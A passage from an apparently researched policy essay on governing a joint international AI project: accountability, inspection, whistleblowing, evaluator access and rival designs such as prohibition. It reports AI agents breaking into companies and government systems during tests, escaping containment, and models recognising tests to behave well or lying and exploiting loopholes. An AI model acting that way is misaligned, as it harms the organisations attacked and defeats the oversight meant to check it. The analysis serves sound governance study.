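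Accountability in this sense always comes after the fact, although fear of punishment can deter people in advance. That fear would not deter a director who expected to take power with the AI, because nobody could punish him if he succeeded. Accountability can therefore deal with lesser abuses, and with preparations for a takeover if someone discovers them in time.

### Who could judge the project

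Grant and Keohane describe two views of who has the right to judge officials. In the first, officials answer to whoever gave them their powers, and in the second, to the people their decisions affect. The World Bank faces both demands, since it answers to the US Treasury as a major shareholder but also says it wants to give poor people more power. The officials running a joint AI project would answer to the member governments under the first view and to almost everyone under the second.

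| Who judges | What they can do | What weakens them |
|---|---|---|
| Member governments | Dismiss the director, cut the budget | The strongest member may be the one at fault |
| Parliaments | Question ministers, refuse money | Ministers can say that the secrets belong to their partners |
| Courts | Order compensation, punish officials | The project's legal immunity |
| Voters in member countries | Remove their governments | They know only what the project publishes |
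| People affected elsewhere | Complain, or press their own governments | They have no vote and no agreed right to a hearing |

Control of the budget is usually one of the strongest ways to hold an international organisation to account, because most depend on government contributions. A successful AI project would earn its own income and could ignore a threat to cut its funds. The treaty could keep this control in place by requiring the project to pay all its income to the members and ask them for a new budget every year.

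Comparable organisations can also check each other's claims. In 1995 Greenpeace said that a Shell oil installation in the North Sea contained 5,000 tons of oil, and an independent certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure. A project that was the only permitted developer of frontier AI would have no comparable organisation to check its claims.

Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations are generally more accountable than companies, campaign groups or undemocratic states, because governments supervise them closely. But these organisations answer mainly to powerful states, which almost nobody can hold to account. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, other governments could do little more than deny that the war was legitimate. Under MacAskill's voting shares, the United States would be the project's main supervisor.

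Giving a voice to everyone affected is harder still. Grant and Keohane point out that, by that standard, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at meetings of the oil exporters' cartel. They suggest more modest methods, such as publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments before adopting it. The project could easily do this for changes to its model specification, which it has no good reason to keep secret.

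### Why courts can seldom help

José Bustani had to go to an employment tribunal because international organisations are immune from national courts. Without this immunity, the host country could control an organisation through its judges, and courts in different countries could give it contradictory orders. A joint AI project would have a further reason for immunity, since an American judge might order it to produce secret training methods as evidence in a lawsuit.

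The harm that immunity can do became clear in Haiti. A cholera epidemic that began there in October 2010 killed almost 10,000 people and infected about 800,000. The evidence pointed to United Nations peacekeepers from Nepal, whose camp had let sewage into a tributary of the country's main river. The UN's 1946 Convention on Privileges and Immunities protects it from lawsuits but requires it to provide another way to settle private claims. The UN promised a claims commission in its agreement with Haiti but never set one up.

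When about 5,000 victims asked for compensation, the UN replied in February 2013 that it could not receive their claims, because considering them would involve reviewing political and policy matters. Victims sued in New York, and in August 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the UN kept its immunity even if it had failed to offer another way to settle the claims. Ban Ki-moon, the secretary-general, apologised that December and announced a $400 million plan, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

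In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court narrowed some international organisations' immunity from lawsuits. The corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local fishermen and farmers said the plant had damaged their livelihoods, and the corporation's own watchdog had found that the corporation supervised the project inadequately. A 1945 US law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. That immunity was nearly absolute in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue foreign governments over commercial activities in the United States. The court ruled seven to one that the law gives organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have today.

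The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that their case was based on conduct in India. The Supreme Court's ruling might matter more to an AI project that sold its services from American data centres. But the Court also noted that founders can write wider immunity into an organisation's charter, and governments setting up a secret AI project would almost certainly do so.

In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from a claim by two men who had worked there, partly because they had another way to bring their complaint. An AI treaty could similarly make immunity depend on a claims tribunal that exists from the first day, with money set aside and judges cleared to read secret files. The tribunal could award compensation without ordering the project to publish anything, which would remove the best argument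 for full immunity.

### Sorting the secrets

A project that treated everything as equally secret would hide its mistakes along with its weights. It could instead sort information into tiers:

| Tier | What it contains | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The model specification, members' votes, the budget, and security incidents once staff have fixed the weakness | Everyone |
| Restricted | Safety evaluations, training plans and full incident reports | Cleared inspectors and parliamentary committees |
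| Custody | Model weights and the parts of the key | Custodians only, none of whom holds a complete copy |

Publishing votes has a drawback, because it lets a government that has bought a vote check how it was cast. But the buyer would normally be in the room anyway, so secrecy would mostly hide the vote from the seller's own citizens. The published budget should show how much computing time each member receives, since members could trade computing time for votes.

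Staff who have made a serious mistake will be tempted to call the evidence dangerous, so inspectors should be able to overrule any decision about which tier a document belongs in, except for the model weights. Secrecy should lapse after, say, two years unless the inspectors renew it.

Cryptography can help with documents that have to stay secret for a while. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing a single word of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody can work backwards from the number to a long secret text. If the project published a hash of the minutes on the day of each board meeting, anyone could check years later that nobody had rewritten them, though not that they were accurate to begin with. Inspectors could also use the hash of a model's weights to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use.

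CFG wants the European institution it proposes to treat secrecy as the exception, so a team that hid information without a clear security reason could lose its programme. The institution would publish safety assessments and disclose the capabilities and goals of its models, including those still in training. CFG also warns against auditing the wrong things, since public bodies often account for every euro of a small project but cannot explain why they started the larger programme.

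The weakness in CFG's proposal is that the board of member governments would have no formal external oversight. Two expert boards would advise it. One would carry out internal audits and publish parts of them without interference from management. The other would check whether staff follow the safety framework, which it would have helped to write. These boards might expose misconduct by the director, but nobody would be responsible for reporting misuse of the project by the governments themselves. CFG expects citizens to hold their representatives to account for strategic decisions, which would require citizens to know how those representatives voted.

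Outsiders would also be able to examine less as the models improved. CFG would first release weights openly, then license them to approved firms, and finally offer the most dangerous models only as a service. This is sensible for security, but independent researchers could study the harmless models thoroughly and the dangerous ones hardly at all, so more of the scrutiny would have to come from the restricted tier.

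### Inspectors who can keep a secret

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected sensitive nuclear sites for decades. Its model inspection agreement of 1972 requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and lets its board and staff see only the confidential information they need. The public gets a short yearly statement of conclusions, but the board can act on evidence the public cannot see. In February 1993, the board met in closed session to look at American satellite photographs of a North Korean nuclear site, then demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the board reported the country to the Security Council that April.

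Inspectors can check something secret without seeing it. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show the inspector only a red or a green light. They built prototypes but never used them on real stockpiles. An AI project could similarly let inspectors send questions to a model and read its answers without giving them access to the weights.

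The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits, because inspectors can weigh plutonium but cannot measure a model's loyalty in the same way. A model that secretly serves someone may also recognise a test and behave well during it. Governments can also obstruct inspections by rejecting individual inspectors, as their agreements with the IAEA allow. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the most experienced ones. To limit this, an AI treaty could allow each member to refuse only one or two candidates a year.

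Parliamentary committees have a stronger claim than inspectors to speak for citizens, but they depend on the people they oversee. When the US Senate's intelligence committee investigated the CIA's interrogation of prisoners, it used computers that the agency provided. CIA employees searched the committee's files, and the agency's director apologised in July 2014. The committee still published a summary of about 500 pages from its report of more than 6,000. A committee overseeing the AI project would need its own computers, and staff whose security clearances did not depend on the project.

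With nine founding countries, each government could refuse to answer its parliament on the grounds that the secret came from an ally. British ministers used this argument for months to keep seven paragraphs out of a court judgment, because they contained US information about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The Court of Appeal published the paragraphs in 2010. A joint committee drawn from all the founders' parliaments would be harder to refuse. Europol, the EU's police agency, has had a joint parliamentary committee since 2017. Its members can question the agency's director but cannot dismiss anyone, so an AI committee should at least be able to force the project's board to vote on the committee's findings.

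### Complaints and whistleblowers

People harmed by the project need somewhere to complain, because inspectors and committees start from their own questions. The World Bank's board created an Inspection Panel for this purpose in September 1993, after an independent review found that the Bank had neglected its own policies when it helped pay for a dam on India's Narmada river. Two or more people can ask for an investigation if they think the Bank has harmed them by breaking its policies. The Panel's three members each serve a single five-year term and can never work for the Bank again, so they have little reason to please it. They can read the Bank's files and interview its staff, but they can't award compensation or stop a project.

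The first complaint to the World Bank's Inspection Panel, about the Arun III dam in Nepal, led the Bank to pull out in 1995. Five years later the Panel criticised a plan to move about 58,000 poor farmers in western China onto land that Tibetans and Mongols used. China gave up the Bank's money and said it would pay for the plan itself. The Panel could therefore change the Bank's actions but not those of a determined government. In the Panel's early years, the Bank's board often refused to let it investigate. In 1999 the board agreed to approve investigations without first arguing over the merits of the complaints.

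A similar panel could compare an AI project's conduct with its published model specification and safety policy. But people harmed by a secret AI operation might never learn of it, unlike villagers harmed by a dam, so the panel would need the power to open investigations itself and to read the records of who used each model and for what.

An oversight body would probably learn much of what it knows from staff. Suppose that *n* people know about a plot and each would independently report it with probability *q*. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 2 per cent, that chance is 98 per cent when 200 people know about the plot, but 18 per cent when ten do. Colleagues influence each other, so the real figures would differ. Still, a project that replaces its researchers with AI systems loses most of its possible whistleblowers. The treaty could require a minimum number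 of people, from several countries, to work on every large training run.

People who report wrongdoing in the project would need protection. In 2014 Anders Kompass, a UN human rights official, gave French authorities a confidential report in which children in the Central African Republic accused French soldiers of sexual abuse. The UN suspended him the next year. A UN tribunal soon had the suspension lifted, and investigators cleared him in January 2016, but he resigned a few months later. National secrecy laws could also put people at risk. An American with a security clearance who gave secrets to a German member of parliament could face prosecution at home, even if the project's rules protected the disclosure. The founding countries would have to change their laws to exempt reports to the project's inspectors or to the joint committee.

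### What the schemes of 2026 could show

AI companies began to try some of this in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reports that the company had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture are excluded. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require the removal of information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified.

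Inspectors of a joint project could work under much the same publication terms. Access during development matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do such work itself, but the point is hard to dispute. The companies differ in how much access they give outside evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

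Six evaluators could not read every test run. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), Anthropic examined more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies. At five minutes a run, six evaluators working full-time would need about a year to read that many. They would have to use AI to choose what to read, and if the joint project were far ahead of everyone else, the best AI for that would be the project's own.

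The White House accord of September relies more on the companies themselves. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that it encourages each company to hire an external auditor, who would report to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that this committee is the company's own board, and no public authority receives the reports. An auditor reporting to a board of governments would probably do better, because governments that distrust each other would check the report for problems, though parliaments and non-members would still learn nothing.

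Recent incidents give little reason to rely on self-reporting. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, and according to Görgen it told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also accessed the websites of two American government bodies, which OpenAI had failed to notice. Outsiders could find those intrusions because they left traces outside the company, but misuse confined to a joint project's data centres would leave no such traces.

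On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). They want developers to report every containment failure to this body, which would eventually publish the reports. Toby Walsh, one of the signatories, compared the idea to how the aviation industry learns from accidents, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). Under international aviation rules, the country where a plane crashes investigates, but the countries of the airline and the manufacturer can send representatives. An AI registry could also let any country whose computers a model attacked send representatives to the investigation.

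Registries built from press reports are a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *OpenAI Bots Escape and Attempt Cyber Attack, Prompting Safety Warnings* (2026) concerns the 700 agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack. The monitor's automated labelling classed it as a possible future hazard, with no report of realised harm, because the news article behind the entry focused on future risks. Mandatory reports would avoid such errors. They also matter because victims often don't know they have been attacked. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models had broken into learned of it from Anthropic.

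The registry could help engineers learn from failures, so it would be useful even if Yann LeCun, who did not sign the letter, is right that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Its more important limit for a joint project is that it would cover only AI that escapes its operators' control. A director who ordered the AI to work for him personally would cause no containment failure, so he would have nothing to report.

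In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compare rivals in the AI race to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but who will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Their remedy is verification together with a witness whom every side believes. They argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and they judge the companies by the companies' own risk thresholds. They propose instead a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both laboratories and governments.

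The objection to evaluators would apply equally to a joint project that chose its own inspectors. China would not take the word of an American non-profit about an American-led consortium. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn at random from the world's population would include only about 90 from MacAskill's nine founding countries, so it could speak for people who have no vote in the project. But its members could not judge a safety test without experts to explain it, and they would have to trust whoever chose the experts. It would also be difficult to protect members who contradicted their own authoritarian governments.

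Governments can also ignore citizens' assemblies. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate unfiltered, but he immediately rejected three of the 149, and parliament weakened many others. An assembly for an AI project would need the right to get answers more than the power to make decisions. The treaty could require member governments to respond publicly to the assembly's questions within perhaps 60 days, and let the cleared inspectors state whether each answer was true.

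## Is one joint project safer than the alternatives?

Votes, divided keys and inspectors can make a joint project safer, but that does not mean governments should build one. Some researchers would rather have several developers, so that no single failure or takeover would be fatal. Others would leave AI to private companies, set up inspections without a joint project, or ban the most powerful systems.

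Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, divides the catastrophic risks of advanced AI into chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to the AI. A joint project that replaced all other developers would help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but it would concentrate power. The main dispute is whether it would also make loss of control less likely.

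### The case for a coalition monopoly

MacAskill, writing for Forethought, compares his plan with a purely American project, regulated private companies and a UN project. He thinks most of the benefit comes from two features: a monopoly on AGI, even a short one, and limits that stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A developer without close rivals could slow down when AI began to improve itself quickly, and he thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. Such a developer could also hold back military uses and ban the most dangerous ones.

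To build a lead over its competitors, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over it. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, a run three times larger is about 8 months ahead of the trend, and one ten times larger is about 17 months ahead. The project could use that time for safety work, provided no rival responded by spending more.

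MacAskill calls a joint multinational project the most desirable feasible option, but he isn't confident about it. Nobody has governed anything this way before. Several governments might decide slowly or badly, and that incompetence could let an AI take over. He also worries that one project would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would.

Forethought had earlier published a more sceptical paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), in which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson guess that merging Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They stress how uncertain this is, but argue that people shouldn't be very confident that centralizing would be good.

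Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Governments can regulate that race, and companies also compete to look responsible, for instance by publishing safety research. China might respond to a merger by pooling its own developers, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies in order to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

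Hadshar and Davidson also list ways that competitors benefit everyone else. Rivals have the skill to spot each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also sell good AI cheaply because another company will if they don't, which leaves the rest of the world less dependent. A single project's rules could require it to do both, but they point out that the project could drop those rules without losing business.

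Their note is mostly about a project close to the American government, so a coalition in which allies had real votes would answer part of the objection. But it would not restore competition, and under MacAskill's rules the United States would still make ordinary decisions alone. The objection therefore applies most strongly to those decisions, such as who gets access to the best models and at what price.

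### Do several projects check each other or race?

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposed a network of laboratories in several democracies. He argues that regulation will never be foolproof, because some countries will have weak rules and some organisations will ignore the rules. He concludes that humanity needs a "Plan B", defensive AI at least as capable as any rogue AI.

The laboratories would be independent non-profits, funded largely by governments, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. They would keep their methods secret from the public but share them with each other. A multilateral umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool computing power and some of the funding.

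Bengio wants the laboratories to share progress so that none gets far ahead. If one created a rogue AI, or one of the democracies collapsed, the others would have comparable systems to resist with. He rejects companies for this work because their investors would want growing sales, which could conflict with safety. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses.

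Whether this is safer than one project depends on whether good AI can contain bad AI, and whether laboratories fail independently. Suppose that a laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of creating a rogue AI, or 20 per cent if it is racing:

| Chance of catastrophe | Without a race | With a race |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 10% | – |
| Five laboratories, and one rogue AI is enough | 41% | 67% |
| Five laboratories, and it takes three rogue AIs | 0.9% | 5.8% |
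| Five laboratories that share the same flaw | 10% | 20% |

If a single rogue AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by releasing a pathogen, each extra laboratory adds danger. If the other laboratories could contain a rogue AI, five laboratories would be safer than one, even while racing. But laboratories that share their best methods will also share mistakes, and then the others offer no protection. Bengio wants each laboratory to try its own approach, which would help but conflicts with keeping them equally capable.

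The network protects better against people plotting to seize power, because someone who took over one of five equal laboratories would still face the other four. But democracies may fail together. A reader commenting on MacAskill and Hadshar's note argues that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so one movement could win power in several member countries. Five laboratories would also give thieves five places to steal from. If the umbrella organisation owned the computers, it would become the single point of failure that Bengio wants to avoid.

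Events in 2026 gave some support to the view that outsiders act as a check. Transluce, for instance, caught intrusions that OpenAI had missed. Competition over safety produced less. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators but gave them weaker access. LawZero, Bengio's own laboratory, does the kind of work he had in mind, but it is a single organisation and not yet a network.

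### Private companies with shareholders everywhere

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a much smaller change. He would leave development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could block a dangerous product. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent each.

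Bostrom mainly argues that property law already works, whereas a new treaty organisation would be slow to set up and untested. Private investors would fund the company, so governments would not have to. Rich and influential shareholders would resist any attempt to seize it. Multinationals protect investments in unstable countries in a similar way, by taking on prominent local families as partners. A rival government that owned shares would also have slightly less reason to race or commit sabotage.

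Bostrom adds that his design is fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership, compared with 0.96 for a project that belonged only to Americans, in equal parts. When one group owns everything in equal parts, the coefficient is 1 minus the group's share of the population. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 9 per cent of the world's people, so a project that belonged equally to their citizens would score about 0.91. Bostrom's argument therefore counts against a national project but not a joint one.

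Shares can also carry unequal votes. In Bostrom's example, some have one vote and others have 1,000. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1 per cent of all shares, their owners would hold 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and wants votes spread widely, but founders and early investors would have strong reasons to insist on shares with extra votes.

MacAskill and Hadshar object that company law was not designed to govern political power. An AGI would by default obey its company's chief executive or board, and a chief executive with AGI might ignore the board. They also expect the host government to step in before then, in haste and without its allies. Bostrom partly concedes this. He thinks ordinary regulation will be too slow if AI advances very quickly, and in that case suggests placing officials inside the company or even forming a public-private partnership.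 The company would then have its closest ties to the host government when its foreign shareholders most needed protection from that government.

Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, which forced the company to disable both. Foreign shareholders would have kept their shares but could not have used either model.

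Bostrom also admits that some countries might prefer a joint project because it would look more legitimate than a foreign company and its profits would not be subject to American tax. He accepts that China might be more willing to close its own projects in favour of an intergovernmental one.

### A partnership that Washington runs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines a joint project with three other institutions. National laws would require developers to report and test training runs above a set amount of computation. An international agency would check that countries enforced these laws, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. In the joint project, the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. They would start with one pilot project and, if it went well, absorb the remaining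 frontier projects.

Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge, models a joint AI project on the F-35 fighter programme because allies shared its cost under American leadership. He ranks this kind of partnership against private and national projects on seven qualities. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. Private projects are the most feasible but rank last on legitimacy, security and safety. The rankings are Belfield's own judgments, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it.

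He expects the United States to make the decisions and its allies and the companies to be informed or consulted, because votes could lead to gridlock or to the United States being outvoted. But the partnership is rated highly for safety and resistance to misuse partly for "including several decision-makers", and in practice there would be only one.

Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer because allies could withdraw, so Washington would have to keep most of them content. Several parliaments would also debate the cost in public. Even if allies had no votes, their presence inside the project would make it hard for a president to hide a plan to use the AI for a surprise attack, which should make China less afraid of one.

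Allies' threat to withdraw would lose force once the model existed. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, had no part in its decisions, and lost access to the bomb after the war. Allies offered the same terms for AI would probably do better to pay for a guaranteed supply of computing power than for a place in the project.

### Inspectors without a project

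Other critics would keep Belfield's inspection agency but drop the joint project, calling a "CERN for AI" a distraction. They argue that the politically realistic version, a European laboratory, would start well behind the leading companies and do little for safety. They think a version in which the leading companies merge and pause would help, but that the companies' chief executives would never agree to it. In their view enforcement is lacking, not research, so they want a treaty with red lines first and then an agency to verify it.

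The nuclear precedent supports the critics' case less clearly than they suggest. The IAEA began work in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and the treaty then gave it much wider inspection duties. A modest agency for AI could likewise start before governments agreed on any red lines. The Montreal Protocol fits the critics' case better because its members tightened its limits over time.

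An inspection agency has a large advantage over a joint project because nobody could take over the world by seizing it. But companies would still race up to the permitted limit, and the agency could only report an attack by hostile AI, not defend the country under attack. Inspectors would also need reliable tests for dangerous AI. These do not exist yet, but a jointly funded safety laboratory could help develop them. A project like LawZero competes with an inspection agency for officials' attention but not for much money.

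### Can anyone enforce a monopoly?

MacAskill's monopoly and the critics' red lines both depend on stopping others from training frontier AI. Bostrom points out that founding a "CERN for AGI" or an "Intelsat for AGI" would not do this by itself. Intelsat had Soviet, national and regional rivals. He doubts that any currently feasible joint project would be big enough to leave its competitors far behind. A joint project would need all capable countries to agree to close their own projects, and countries willing to sign that might also accept a company with shareholders worldwide.

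This weakens the case for a joint project, because much of the safety its supporters promise would come from the ban, which governments could adopt without the project. Governments could hardly keep the monopoly without the ban.

The chip supply makes a ban more practical than it may seem. Belfield notes that each nuclear-related product that governments control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States agreed, they could keep most new chips away from a country that broke the rules. They could not control China's own chipmakers or chips already sold.

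Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit based on computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today could be matched with 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and far more groups could afford to train an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues, at MIRI, would therefore also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence. This would make the ban last longer, but research restrictions are much harder to police than a ban on large data centres, since a researcher can improve an algorithm on paper.

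### Can a well-run project make AI safe?

MIRI's case for prohibition starts from the claim that nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its makers intend. Developers train a model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can say with certainty why it made a particular choice. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. Many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 per cent, and MIRI argues that regulators would never accept such odds from a nuclear power station.

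MIRI argues that a careful joint project would fail for the same reason as a careless company. It proposes that the United States and China instead lead a halt to AI development that might last decades. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. MIRI acknowledges that people would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and there would be some risk of authoritarian abuse.

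Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has moved in the same direction. He co-wrote the 2023 MAGIC proposal for a single permitted developer, but his *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published in September 2026, calls only for a ban. The ban he wants would cover only superintelligence, so that countries could keep developing other AI for defence and business. He says that merely slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction.

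MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the way a project is organised affects its risk of becoming an autocracy more than its risk of building misaligned AI. MIRI could agree but conclude that, if no design handles misalignment much better than another, the only way to reduce that risk is to stop development.

The disagreement is largely about how long safety research will take. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A coalition without China would have those six months plus whatever it gained by pooling chips and researchers. That could be enough if the remaining problems are mostly engineering, or if AI can do much of the safety research. If solving them takes decades, a coalition that paused for a year would face the same danger a year later.

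Prohibition would also be hard to sustain, because two rival governments would have to keep the agreement through several changes of leader while each suspected the other of cheating. If the halt broke down, whoever had prepared in secret would have a large lead, and might not be the most careful developer. A ban on future systems would not cover the models companies already have, some of which broke into other organisations in 2026. And if researchers solved the safety problem, governments would still have to decide who should build the first superintelligence. A joint project might then be the best option, with far better odds of success than today.

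### Would the United States accept limits?

MacAskill describes two situations in which American leaders might consider a joint project. In one, they think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and cost-sharing is a comparatively strong reason to join. In the other, they expect AI to improve itself explosively. Washington would then pay much more to get ahead safely, and other governments, afraid of losing all their power, might make extreme threats, including threats to attack data centres. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely in the second situation, but that the first situation is more likely.

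American officials became more alarmed in 2026. According to Persuasion, the head of the National Security Agency said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The administration responded with voluntary testing before release and then with the export controls on foreigners. It increased its own control and gave other governments no say. This was one episode, and it concerned hacking rather than self-improving AI, so it does not disprove MacAskill's guess. But it is the best evidence so far of how the US government acts when alarmed, and the allies would need a vote on such decisions under his treaty.

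Limits on AI companies found more support in Washington than limits on the government. Miotti reports that Vice President J. D. Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation to ban superintelligence and work towards an international ban. In late November, after Meta's head of AI warned that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But Trump opposed "globalist regulation", and the accord his administration reached with AI companies is voluntary. A congressional ban on superintelligence would not give any ally a vote over American AI.

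China offered nothing closer to joint development. It promoted its own bodies, objected to American-led clubs, and reached only narrow agreements with the United States. Given that record, inspections or a specific ban look slightly more achievable than a shared project, because they would not require either country to show the other its best models.

Middle powers mostly chose efforts that needed no permission from Washington, such as LawZero and the Paris Call. Some people in Britain advocated prohibition, but the government did not commit to it. Hunt urged the country to lead a pause in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, and Alex Sobel, an MP, introduced a bill in September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) treats his bill as part of a wider movement that includes the American bills, but British bills without government backing rarely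 become law. When world leaders at the UN called for restraint, also in September, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words in *Statement* but said the urgency required practical solutions.

Many of these offers to pause are conditional. Hunt quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as willing to advocate a pause if other companies and countries would follow. A government could sincerely make the same offer without anyone stopping. An inspection agency would help because it could show each side whether the others had stopped. It would also be useful to a joint project if governments later chose to build one.

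### The designs compared

A joint project would probably be safer than a purely American one, provided allies had votes on major decisions and the United States could not change that rule alone. The case for it is weaker when the alternative is several regulated companies with inspectors, because the project would need the same inspections and would also create something worth seizing. The case is stronger if a single rogue AI could cause a catastrophe that other AI could not contain, since fewer developers would mean fewer chances of that happening.

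In the table below, speed means how soon a design could start to reduce the risks. The ratings are rough judgments based on the arguments above, and the feasibility ratings rest mainly on what governments did in 2026.

| Design | Risk of capture | Risk of racing | Speed | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition monopoly with votes for allies | High, though allies could block major decisions | Low among members, high if China stays out | Slow: needs a treaty and new data centres | Low, unless a crisis changes minds |
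| Several regulated companies | Moderate, unless one gets far ahead | High | Fast for the companies, slower for the rules | High for the companies, uncertain for the rules |
| Network of defensive laboratories | Low, unless one body controls the computers | Moderate | Fast to start, slow to reach the frontier | Moderate: two governments have funded one laboratory |
| Companies with worldwide shareholders | Moderate to high, depending on share votes and the host | High with several companies, lower with one | Fast | Moderate, but low for Chinese investors |
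| Partnership led by the United States | High, because Washington decides | Low among allies, high with China | Moderate: starts with a pilot | Moderate: costs Washington little power |
| Inspection agency alone | Low: inspectors own no frontier AI | Moderate: companies race up to the limit | Moderate if it starts small | Moderate abroad, low in Washington |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Low while it holds, though its enforcers gain power | Low if the United States and China comply, high if either cheats | Slow | Low, but support is growing |
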